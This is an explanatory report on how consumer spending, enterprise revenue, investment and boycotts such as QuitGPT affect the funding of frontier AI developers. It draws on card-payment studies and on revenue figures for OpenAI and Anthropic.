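# Can weak consumer demand slow the race to build frontier AI?

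## How does customers' money turn into more capable AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, do this work, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their largest expense is compute, the processing power needed to develop and run models, which comes from specialised chips in very large data centres. Because so many private individuals use these products, they might be able to slow development by not paying for them. But businesses, governments and armed forces might fund it anyway. Which outcome is more likely depends on how customers' payments lead to better models.

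### From a subscription to a better model

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), describes a flywheel in which spending on compute leads to more capable models, which make better products, which more people use. That use brings in revenue, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation".

Consumers are individuals who buy for their own use with their own money, mostly through monthly subscriptions. Enterprise customers are businesses and other organisations that buy subscriptions for their staff, or pay by use when they build a model into their own software. Government buyers, including armed forces, spend public money. A programmer who pays for a coding assistant with her own money counts here as a consumer, even if she uses it only at work. Someone on the free version of ChatGPT adds nothing to consumer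 demand, although OpenAI can sell advertisers the chance to reach them. Business demand is partly derived demand, meaning that it depends on what a firm's own customers will buy. For example, a law firm pays for AI because its clients pay for legal work.

Revenue then attracts capital, and expected revenue attracts more. Developers often announce run-rate revenue, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains as a projection, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. A company that took in $1 billion in May would report a run-rate of $12 billion, even if it had earned only $3 billion since January. For a company growing that fast, the run-rate is well above what customers have paid over the past year, and it predicts future revenue only if they stay. Investors also consider other signs. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), also by Friar, lists user growth,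 enterprise commitments, revenue and technical progress among the evidence behind the company's investment decisions. Consumers therefore provide both cash and a reason to expect more later, and a wave of cancellations could hurt those expectations more than the company's current finances.

AI developers spend capital on compute and staff. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' data centres. Developers have to arrange capacity years ahead, so they are exposed if customers leave. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any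 time, but the company would still have to pay for its compute.

Only part of this compute, called research compute, goes into developing and training better models. Serving compute answers customers' requests. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Customers' money pays for serving first, including serving people who pay nothing. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* includes compute for free users in the cost of running a model, along with some staff, sales and marketing costs.

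Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was losing money on consumers because it subsidised their use. If so, consumers as a group were not paying for research, and OpenAI would have had more chips and cash for research the next month if some of the costlier ones had left. Individual users differ. A free user only costs the company money until an advertiser pays for his attention, while a subscriber who asks two questions a week is probably profitable. But a developer that loses money on its consumers overall is keeping them mainly for what they, or advertisers, may pay later.

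In the last step, developers use compute and staff to make AI more capable. Epoch AI finds that the final training runs that produce new models account for a small fraction of research compute spending. Much of the rest goes to experiments, in which researchers try out ideas and keep the ones that work, including methods that get more capability out of the same chips. Money therefore pays for progress through both bigger training runs and more experiments.

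People disagree about how much AI progress depends on money. In a discussion under a post by the writer Benjamin Todd, one participant argued that AI is unusually sensitive to investment, because progress is driven by growth in compute and in the number of researchers, and investment drives both. Another agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow capabilities a lot, but said that much of the coming growth will come from investment already made, so the effects of a cut might take a couple of years to appear. AI models have also begun to help lower costs. OpenAI says that its GPT-5.6 Sol model helped cut the cost of serving its models by a fifth. Savings like that let a company do more with each dollar, so a given loss of revenue may reduce capabilities less than it once did.

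Better models bring in more customers, which completes the cycle. Friar's main evidence for this cycle is that OpenAI's compute and revenue both grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The match is striking, but it does not show that revenue paid for the compute. Friar herself mostly thinks compute drove revenue, since compute was scarce and more of it would have brought in customers faster. If compute came first, someone other than the customers had to pay for it.

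### Where other money comes in

Investors are the most familiar outside source of money. They buy shares in a developer and hope that its future profits will justify the price. Lenders have become more important. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Sarah Myers West told a US Senate committee in 2026 that large technology companies had paid for most AI infrastructure out of revenue for years, until the cost of data centres pushed the industry into debt. Myers West, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the industry, worries especially about loans from private funds and about debt that technology companies keep off their balance sheets by placing it in separate legal entities.

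Suppliers also fund AI developers. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest in OpenAI, which uses Nvidia's chips. Myers West calls such arrangements circular, and they make it harder to tell how much final customers want the product. Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry, argues in *The AI Demand Bubble* (Where's Your Ed At) that most of the growth in cloud companies' AI revenue is OpenAI and Anthropic spending on compute. If he is right, a cloud provider's rising AI sales are poor evidence of demand from other customers, since much of the money may have come from investors.

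A parent company can pay for AI development out of its other profits, which is a cross-subsidy. Google has an enormous income from businesses older than Gemini, and cancelling an AI subscription does not reduce that income. A person who clicks on advertisements in Google Search helps to pay for Gemini even if they have never opened it.

The state can buy AI, but it can also support the build-up without buying anything. Myers West gives examples from the United States, including public land for data centres and federal backing for a loan to restart a nuclear plant that is meant to supply Microsoft's data centres. She regards this as the beginning of a bailout. Others might call it ordinary industrial policy, but either way it lowers the cost of building without relying on customers' money.

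These funding sources free developers from their customers to different degrees. Shareholders and lenders expect future customers to repay them, so their money only delays the need for sales. A parent company's profits or public funds can support a developer for longer without AI sales, as long as the parent's shareholders or the legislature tolerate it.

### Not buying, refusing and opposing

People who say that the public is "rejecting AI" may mean different kinds of behaviour. One is non-adoption, where people do not buy a product because it is not worth the price to them. A student who finds the free version good enough is a non-adopter. She is not protesting, and a lower price or a better product could persuade her to pay.

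Refusal means declining a product because you object to it or its maker, even when it would be useful to you. For example, the organisers of the QuitGPT boycott of early 2026 objected to a donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a fund supporting Donald Trump, and to the US immigration agency's use of a recruitment tool that ran on an OpenAI model. *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, an opinion piece in the Irish Examiner, calls on Europeans to join and gives the boycott's reasoning in its title. A discount is unlikely to bring such people back, though a change in the company's conduct might.

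The boycotters are counting more on investors' reaction to cancelled subscriptions than on the lost revenue itself. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* quotes Scott Galloway, a marketing professor who promoted a related campaign, as saying that even a small number of people leaving could mean a sizeable fall in subscription growth and market value. The columnist had cancelled her own subscription and did not expect OpenAI to notice.

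Political opposition acts on other parts of the chain. Residents who vote against a data centre, or campaigners who want a law to limit AI, are trying to restrict what developers may build, whoever is paying. Many of them may use ChatGPT every day. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) names a serious data-centre ban, driven by popular distrust, as one of the few things that could disrupt the present course of AI. Such a ban could stop construction while sales were still rising. Political opposition is therefore separate from consumer demand, and its successes are not evidence of consumers' power. Non-adoption and refusal do belong to consumer demand, because both mean that people don't spend their own money, though the same person can cancel a subscription and also oppose a data centre.

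### What it would mean to slow the race

Suppose developers spend 100 units of money on AI this year and would spend 200 next year if demand were strong. If weak demand leads them to spend 150 instead, spending still grows, but more slowly. If they spend 100 again, spending is level, and if they spend 60, it falls. People who predict a "slowdown" often don't say which of these they mean.

Compute can keep growing even when spending stays level. A company that buys the same value of chips every year keeps adding to its stock, as long as the older chips still run. Old chips have also held their value. Second Thoughts describes rising rents in 2026 for chips that were already four years old. But a developer that rents its compute gets only about the same capacity each year for the same spending, plus whatever it gains from falling prices. Of these cases, only falling spending might shrink total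 compute, and only if the fall is deep or long enough for old chips to go out of use faster than new ones arrive.

To slow the frontier, a loss of demand also has to reach the leading developers together, or be large enough at one of them that the others cannot take up its customers, chips and staff. The MediaPost columnist left ChatGPT for Claude, so Anthropic gained the customer OpenAI lost, and the frontier as a whole lost little or nothing. A critic of such campaigns writes in Independent Australia that leaving one digital service often means moving to another that runs on the same infrastructure. Compute can change hands too. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, built more data-centre capacity than it needed for its own models and has rented some of it to its rivals Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

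Second Thoughts argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on the leading American companies, using their models to generate training data and following them into areas where they have succeeded. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, China might slow as well. But that would require a setback at both companies, which a boycott of a single brand cannot cause.

### Two opposed theses

Some expect weak demand to end the build-up. Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025) that customers are unlikely to pay enough for what the models do. He expects Chinese competition and an oversupply of AI services to push prices down while the cost of serving customers keeps rising faster than revenue. In his account, revenue cannot cover the cost of the data centres, so companies must borrow heavily against chips that may be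 obsolete within two or three years. He concludes that the bubble will pop at some point. He adds that builders will run short of labour, materials and power connections, and that ever larger models are already bringing smaller and smaller gains.

Storm's claim about the models now looks wrong, because they kept improving quickly through 2026. That weakens his case, since he expected low revenue partly because he thought the services were "rather modest". But his case could still hold, because even an excellent product can sell for less than it costs to provide, especially when several companies offer something similar. The forecaster Peter Wildeford replies in *AI is probably not a bubble* that customers plainly do pay for AI, and that the open question is whether revenue can grow fast enough to match the investment. He concedes less to Storm than he may seem to, but he does move the argument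 from whether people want AI to how much they will pay and how soon.

The opposite view is that other buyers make consumers irrelevant. Mao makes the boldest version of this argument in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, a personal essay about the whole economy. He argues that an economy with advanced AI could in principle do without human consumers, though he concedes that growth led by investment and government spending has always run out in the past, including in the Soviet Union and the United States. Applied to AI developers, his argument would mean that businesses and states could keep paying for better models however few households subscribed. Because the claim is only about what is possible, it leaves open whether those buyers will pay enough.

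Two more cautious writers partly support this view, though neither says that consumers do not matter. Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, says that really substantial revenue began when the companies sold coding agents, programs that carry out long software tasks, at enterprise prices. Newman, in Second Thoughts, thinks it possible but unlikely that revenue growth will slow enough to end the leading companies' run of success, and he expects capabilities to keep advancing.

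The two theses are less opposed than they sound. Storm writes about customers in general, so his prediction could come true because businesses stopped paying. The build-up would then end for lack of demand, but consumers would have had very little to do with it.

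## How much do consumers pay for AI, and what happens when they refuse it?

More than a billion people use AI, but few of them pay for it themselves. ChatGPT alone had about 900 million weekly users in early March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers, or roughly one for every 18 of those users. Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT, believes the company has room to quadruple its subscribers, which would be about 200 million, but he expects them always to be a minority of users.

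Computing power was expensive in the months after ChatGPT's launch, and a paid tier helped OpenAI keep the site usable while giving keen users greater access. "We weren't even trying to make money," Turley said. OpenAI now values the revenue, but only about one in eighteen users has a subscription, so most people who turn against ChatGPT have no payment to withdraw.

People do get value from the free versions. For the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, economists asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up every AI chatbot for a month. They used the answers to estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Their estimate for the United States was $183 billion a year in July 2026, up from $116 billion twelve months before.

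The total is spread very unevenly across users. In the March 2026 survey, the average user wanted about $125 to give up all their chatbots for a month, but the median user wanted only about $11. So half of all users would accept well under $20, the monthly price of a standard subscription to just one chatbot. People usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so even $11 may overstate what the median user would spend. Most of the users in this lower half are plain non-adopters, who like the free product but wouldn't miss it much.

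### What card payments show

The best evidence on who pays for AI comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the credit and debit card records of 174 million American consumers for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The records contain 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026. Many people own several cards, and their subscriptions may not appear on one they use only twice a month. The researchers therefore kept only the months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million consumers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

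In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The share paying OpenAI was 2.4%, and the share paying Anthropic was 0.5%. Those two shares add up to 2.9% without Google's and xAI's customers, so some people must have paid for more than one service. Nearly all the payers were on basic plans that cost $30 a month or less. People earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely as older people. These ratios are modest enough that paying for AI is unusual even among high earners.

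If 2.9% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States pay for AI, that is a little under 8 million people. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, puts the number nearer 6 million. At $20 a month each, they would spend roughly $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion a year, or about 1% of the surplus that the Stanford economists estimate. American consumers pay very little for a great deal of AI, and someone else covers the rest of the cost.

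Other counts are close to this one. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports PNC Bank data showing that about 2% of households pay for AI, many of them with high incomes. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) puts the share at 3%.

Still, 2.9% probably understates the share of people whose money reaches the developers. The card data cover only the United States and leave out free users and anyone whose employer pays. Faisal adds that the data may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores, where the charge carries the store's name. If 2.4% of American adults pay OpenAI, that is about 6.5 million people, or only about an eighth of the company's 50 million subscribers. Either most of its subscribers live outside the United States or the card data miss many Americans, and quite possibly both.

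The study has not been peer reviewed. Its data come from the payments company Fiserv, which pays Yao as a consultant. Yao and Egan are also unpaid members of Fiserv's advisory council. Yao says Fiserv did not direct the study's design, analysis or publication. It is unclear which way these ties would bias a count of chatbot subscriptions.

### Subscribers come and go

People who start paying for AI often stop. Of OpenAI's first-time subscribers, 77% were still paying after one month, 65% after three, 55% after six and about 45% after a year, according to Faisal's summary of the study. OpenAI kept the largest share of the four companies. Anthropic kept about 30% after a year, and Google kept the smallest share. Netflix and Spotify kept around 70% in the same card data.

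Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, also compares these rates with business software, where the median supplier keeps 91% of its revenue from one year to the next. Lisa concedes that the two are not directly comparable. Part of the gap comes from how they are measured, since a supplier that loses a tenth of its customers can still keep nearly all its revenue if those customers are small.

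Retention this low makes it hard to grow. A company with 100 new subscribers that wants 200 a year later has to find 155 more if it keeps 45 of them, as OpenAI does, and 170 more if it keeps 30. So far the companies have still grown. PNC's figures show the share of households that pay rising by about 155% in a year, and Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* shows the share of cardholders who pay roughly doubling, across all age and income groups. Subscribers who have stayed a long time are presumably the loyal ones, so a company's losses should ease as they make up more of its customers. PNC describes subscriptions as "getting stickier", which is compatible with what Egan and colleagues found because retention can improve and still be poor.

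A customer who cancels a subscription has not necessarily given up on AI, either. The retention rates cover each company separately, so someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude counts as a loss to OpenAI even though she still pays for a frontier model. Some people who cancel resubscribe later or pay another way.

Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major model releases. According to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, the share of users who switch from another company or resubscribe rises by about 25% in the month when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, and is still up 23% the month after. This gives developers a reason to keep building stronger models even if the consumer market is small and flat, because a company that stopped would lose subscribers to one that didn't.

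There is some disagreement about whether people choose between these services or subscribe to several. Jonathan Gropper, an attorney whom Lisa interviewed, thinks advanced users keep several subscriptions for different jobs. The card data partly support his view, since paying for two or more services is common. But this has become less common as each company's models have gained more of the others' abilities.

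### What happens when the price goes up

Egan and colleagues built a structural model to estimate how consumers would respond to changes that haven't happened yet. The model is a set of equations, fit to the payment data, that describe how people choose and how companies set prices. The part describing consumers follows earlier work by the economist Matthew Gentzkow. Each month a consumer can buy nothing, one service or several together, and he picks the option worth the most to him after subtracting its price.

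The difficulty is in how to read a person who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude. He may simply be very keen on AI, or each service may make the other more useful to him. In a model of this type, the value of the pair is

value(both) = value(ChatGPT) + value(Claude) + Γ

where Γ (gamma) is the extra value, or the loss of value, from having the two together. A positive Γ means that they are complements, like a printer and ink. A negative Γ makes them substitutes, so that the second subscription is worth less to someone who already has the first. A single month's purchases can't separate a high Γ from a general enthusiasm for AI, because both produce people with two subscriptions. The researchers could follow the same consumers month after month, and this let them tell the two apart. Roughly speaking, enthusiasm is a lasting trait of the person, while Γ shows up in what happens to one subscription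 when he starts or stops the other.

Researchers found that consumers differ a lot in how much they want AI and much less in which company they want it from. 凤凰网 reports a correlation of 0.89 between people's taste for OpenAI's products and their taste for Anthropic's, where 1 would mean the two always go together. The services have also become closer substitutes as their abilities have converged.

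Consumers with these tastes are very sensitive to price. 凤凰网 reports the study's estimate of price elasticity as about -4.6, meaning that a 1% price rise reduces the quantity people buy by about 4.6%. Faisal describes the same result as a 46% fall in demand after a 10% price rise.

Neither of these reports specifies whether that number describes one company raising its price alone or all of them raising prices together, and the difference matters a lot. The first is much more likely. Economists who estimate models of competing products normally report how each product's sales respond to its own price, and a very high value is what one would expect when customers see several services as nearly identical. It would be strange for people to abandon AI altogether so readily over a couple of dollars when the study also finds that they have a strong taste for AI in general.

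If OpenAI had 1,000 subscribers on its $20 plan and raised the price to $22 while its rivals kept their prices the same, 460 subscribers would leave on Faisal's reading, and monthly revenue would fall from $20,000 to $11,880. That slightly overstates the loss, because an elasticity strictly describes small changes. If the elasticity stayed at -4.6 as the price rose from $20 to $22, about 355 subscribers would leave and revenue would still fall, to about $14,200.

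Much of the money OpenAI loses in this example would stay in the industry. Some people who cancel would subscribe to Google's or Anthropic's service instead. Others would move down to the $8 ChatGPT Go plan, which PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads Consumer AI Use as OpenAI Pushes New Paid Tiers* describes as aimed at free users who want more messages and images. The rest would go back to the free version.

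If all four companies raised their prices by 10% on the same day, fewer people would cancel because there would be no cheap rival of similar quality to switch to. For illustration, if the elasticity for the whole market were -1.5, the companies would lose 15% of their subscribers but only 6.5% of their revenue. The figure of -4.6 is therefore evidence that each company has a weak hold on its customers, not that demand for AI is about to collapse.

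Buyers who pay by use seem less sensitive to price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* estimates a price elasticity just above one for access to models through OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure. At that elasticity, a seller that raises its price slightly loses about as much revenue from reduced use as it gains by charging more for the remaining use.

By a standard result in economics, a company that sets its price to maximize profit from its current customers will choose a margin, as a share of the price, equal to one divided by the elasticity (ignoring the minus sign). With the consumer estimate, that is 1/4.6, or about 22%. On a $20 plan, the company would keep about $4.35 after the cost of serving the customer, and only that part could go towards research. A developer that charges less to grow keeps less, and Axios reported in March that OpenAI was losing money on its consumers as a group.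 So even a large fall in subscriptions may take little away from the research budget, at least directly.

Prices have roughly fit the model. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* reports that Google cut its top plan from $250 to $200 a month and set off price competition in the United States, while Meta began testing subscriptions that start at $7.99. PYMNTS attributes the cuts to slower subscriber growth and more careful spending by businesses. Consumer Edge sees no sign of slower growth in its card data, so the slowdown may not have been general. Faisal, however, describes companies raising prices and promoting more expensive plans. Both accounts can be true, since a company can discount its basic plan while steering heavy users towards an expensive one.

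Egan and colleagues conclude that consumers will get a large share of the value AI creates, unless one company pulls well ahead in quality. But they also note that consumers could matter more to AI companies than you'd expect from what they pay, because the companies generally don't train models on their business customers' data. What consumers type may therefore be especially important for improving future models. If that is right, people who stop using a chatbot deprive the company of something useful even if they never paid. It's hard to say how much this is worth. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, so OpenAI would have to lose a great many before it ran short of conversations.

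### Worried people still use AI

Many people are uneasy about AI, though opinion polls don't determine what people buy. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* cites a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the use of AI, and a Gallup survey in which only 22% of Generation Z, now in their teens and twenties, felt excited about it. Axios suggests that the companies developing AI will regret ignoring these attitudes once they have shareholders who expect growth every quarter.

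People's behavior looks quite different from what they say. The number of American adults who use chatbots rose from about 98 million in July 2025 to 115 million in March 2026. User growth also pushed the Stanford estimate up again by July, although the value each user placed on the tools fell slightly. The share of people who pay roughly doubled over the year. Younger consumers are more likely to pay than older ones, even though their generation showed little enthusiasm in the Gallup poll.

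A person can be "more concerned than excited" about where AI is taking society and still use ChatGPT to fix her CV. She may even use it because she is worried. Axios describes a 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina who feels she has to learn to use AI to stay competitive in the job market, even where it conflicts with her ethics. If many people are in her position, concern and use could both keep growing for quite a while. None of these polls asked people whether they would give up a service they find useful, which is what refusal requires. A boycott is the nearest thing to a test of that.

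### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT began over OpenAI's political ties and became a mass campaign at the end of February 2026. Anthropic had refused to give the US Department of Defense unrestricted use of its models, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to run its models on the military's classified network. The organisers accused OpenAI of risking mass surveillance and autonomous weapons for profit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force.

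The campaign soon claimed more than 1.5 million participants, and later 2.5 million. These are the organisers' own counts, and they do not measure cancelled subscriptions. Farrant reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* that the first total included people who had cancelled, shared boycott messages on social media or signed up on the campaign's website, so someone who shared a message and kept using ChatGPT would count. IBTimes UK describes the same 1.5 million as users who had signed a pledge to delete the app, a much narrower group.

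The boycott could have cost OpenAI at most around 3% of its annual revenue. If all 2.5 million participants had been subscribers on the $20 plan and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 5% of its 50 million subscribers and $50 million a month, or $600 million over a year. Its run-rate revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. With 1.5 million participants, the loss would have been less than 2% of revenue. The true loss must have been far smaller, because most ChatGPT users don't pay and many participants can't have cancelled anything. By comparison, OpenAI ordinarily loses 23 of every 100 new subscribers within a month.

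The most quoted number from the episode is a 295% rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT mobile app on 28 February, according to the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. That means about four times as many deletions as before, but the number of people can't be worked out from the percentage alone. IBTimes UK compares the rise with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent", which probably refers to the usual day-to-day change in the number of uninstalls. If 9% of users deleted the app each day, ChatGPT would lose half its users in a little over a week. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, although many people probably did both.

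The figures for new installations of ChatGPT are less dramatic but perhaps more informative. They fell 13% on 28 February and another 5% the next day, so even at the height of the anger, more than four-fifths of the usual number of people were still downloading it. Its ratings suffered more, with one-star reviews up 775% in a day.

There is little sign that the boycott did lasting damage to OpenAI's business. In April, two months after the Pentagon deal, OpenAI still had by far the most paying customers in the American card data, nearly five times as many as Anthropic. In June it had 50 million subscribers. It might have had more without the boycott, and if subscriber growth did slow in the spring, as PYMNTS reports, QuitGPT could be part of the reason, but cheaper rivals would explain the slowdown just as well. These figures don't show the drop we would expect if the campaign had permanently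 taken away a large part of OpenAI's consumer income.

### Where the customers went

Anthropic gained at least part of what OpenAI lost. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on the weekend after the deal, ahead of ChatGPT in second. On 28 February, Claude's US usage was 51% higher than in the preceding days, according to Sensor Tower. The campaign recommended some smaller services that it considered more private or that were open-source, such as Confer, Alpine and Lumo, but it also suggested Claude and Google's Gemini. Among the large companies' alternatives, it warned people against only xAI's Grok. People who followed this advice could easily have moved from one frontier developer to another.

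Still, the boycott doesn't fully explain Claude's success. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, notes that Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, and had been in the top ten ever since. Free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year, and daily sign-ups had quadrupled, but both figures include January and most of February, before the boycott began. On Google's Android store, Claude was fifth, still behind ChatGPT in second.

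The payment data have a similar problem. From January to April 2026, according to Faisal, the proportion of buyers who paid Anthropic grew threefold, following the launch of Claude 4.6. The Super Bowl advertisements and the entire boycott also fell in those months. The total therefore doesn't show how many of the new customers wanted a better model and how many wanted to get away from OpenAI, and some surely wanted both.

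New Claude users also aren't necessarily former ChatGPT users. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, looks at app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. When one company launched a major product, the whole category tended to grow, and there was little sign that the leading assistants took users from each other. This seems to conflict with what Egan and colleagues found about switching, but the two studies cover different people. Most app users pay nothing, so they can keep three assistants on the same phone for free, while someone who pays $20 a month has more reason to choose. The app data also end before QuitGPT, and a boycott gives people a reason to leave, which a product launch does not.

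People who boycotted OpenAI probably moved to a rival, but this has not been proven because no one has published figures that track where individual customers went. The claim rests mainly on evidence that consumers want AI, care little about who makes it, and see the main services as nearly the same. Such customers can easily drop ChatGPT in protest, but they have little reason to go without a chatbot afterwards. A boycott of one company is therefore easy to join but nearly useless for slowing frontier development.

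The QuitGPT boycott could still be useful in other ways. If customers will leave over a military contract, a company has a reason to be careful about which contracts it signs, and Altman evidently felt he had to defend OpenAI's contract in public within days. Many of the boycotters wanted companies to be more careful, and would have been happy for Anthropic to win. QuitGPT never asked them to give up all frontier models, which many of them value and couldn't replace with anything as good.

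### A company that depended on consumers

Character.AI is an example of a consumer AI business without large sales to other businesses or a rich parent company. Its users chat with artificial companions and fictional characters, and it earned money from subscriptions and advertising. Investors once valued it at over $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of that valuation.

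Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't prove that consumers can bring down an AI company, because the public had not abandoned it in the way QuitGPT wanted people to abandon OpenAI. Futurism's report on the bankruptcy in October 2026 recalls the lawsuits the company had faced over the deaths of users who were minors. Such cases are expensive to fight and settle, and they deter investors. They also reduced Character.AI's audience, because in late 2025, under pressure over children's safety, the company itself stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

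Lawsuits are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A larger company could have absorbed them, and many consumer services with millions of users have failed to earn enough from each one to cover their costs. Character.AI's users were young and used to getting the service free, so the company was badly placed to raise prices when its legal bills grew. The legal trouble and low income made each other worse, and any estimate of how much each contributed would be guesswork. But there was evidently still demand for the product, because somebody paid $32 million for it, and the company says the service will keep running.

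Character.AI's bankruptcy made little difference to frontier AI development. Google had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology in August 2024, and Character.AI then relied more on models that others had built. By the time it ran out of money, its best-known researchers had been working for a frontier developer for two years.

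## How much of the developers' revenue comes from consumers?

Character.AI had no other income to rely on when its users paid too little, but frontier developers do not depend on consumers alone. Some sell mainly to businesses, and others belong to companies that make their money from advertising, cloud computing or rockets.

### OpenAI

Consumers supplied about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60% at the start of 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI's CFO, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that businesses now supplied more revenue than consumers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. She had not expected the two to be equal until the end of the year.

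OpenAI's consumer revenue kept growing while its share of the company's total revenue fell. *OpenAI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts the company's run-rate revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and $20 billion in 2025. Friar's figure for August was $40 billion. Multiplying these totals by the consumer shares roughly shows what each group paid.

| | Run-rate revenue | Consumer share | From consumers | From businesses |
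|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6 billion | about 75% | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $20 billion | 60% | $12 billion | $8 billion |
| August 2026 | $40 billion | just under 50% | just under $20 billion | just over $20 billion |

Consumers were paying OpenAI about four times as much as in 2024, and businesses more than thirteen times as much.

The last consumer figure is surprisingly large. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers in June, and at $20 a month each they would pay $12 billion a year. Either the number of subscribers jumped over the summer or a good part of the money comes from people on expensive plans. Someone who pays $200 a month brings in as much revenue as ten people who pay $20. Few people spend that much on a chatbot for fun, so many of these subscribers are probably programmers and other professionals who buy it for work, and they are unlikely to cancel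 because attitudes toward AI change.

The balance has probably moved further towards businesses since August. OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, steep price cuts and AI agents that automate work for customers. The Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 reported in the headline of *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026) that the enterprise business doubled in the third quarter.

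If that is right, consumers probably supplied between a third and a little under half of OpenAI's revenue in the autumn of 2026. Suppose businesses supplied 40% of revenue in the second quarter, as they did at the start of the year. They would have paid about $2.7 billion that quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, leaving consumers with 46% of the total. Businesses can have paid at most about $3.3 billion in the second quarter, unless consumer revenue fell. Doubling that gives $6.6 billion for the third quarter and leaves consumers with 34%.

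### Anthropic

Anthropic had to publish much more about its customers because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, which draws on the company's amended filing with the US securities regulator, reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than seven times the total for all of 2025. Usage-based payments made up 79% of that revenue ($26.3 billion), and subscriptions made up 21% ($6.9 billion).

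Developers charge customers who pay for use by the token, a chunk of text that is usually shorter than a word. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model costs $4 for every million tokens it reads and $20 for every million it writes. A person chatting uses few tokens, but an agent that reads a company's code, edits it and runs tests can use millions. A customer's bill can therefore grow greatly even if no more people use the product.

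The 21% is the share of revenue from subscriptions, which businesses buy as well as consumers. Anthropic sells individuals a Pro plan at $20 a month and Max plans at $100 or $200. It sells businesses Team plans, at $20 to $125 a month for each member of staff, and Enterprise plans that combine a fee per person with charges for use. Treating the 21% as the consumer share would therefore include some business spending. It would also leave out consumers who pay by the token, such as hobbyists, because their spending is counted as payment for use.

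The first error is probably much larger, because firms buy hundreds of seats at a time and hobbyists spend little. If a third of subscription revenue came from business seats, consumers would account for about 14% of Anthropic's revenue. The exact share is unknown but very likely below a fifth.

Business users also bring in more revenue per person than consumers. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that employers pay an average of just under $75 a month for each Enterprise user who doesn't write code. Even these light users bring in nearly four times the price of a Pro plan.

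### Anthropic's largest customers

About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. They accounted for 74% of its revenue and spent an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 26% came from roughly 40 million smaller customers, who spent an average of about $230. This group presumably includes both firms that spent $90,000 and people who subscribed for one month.

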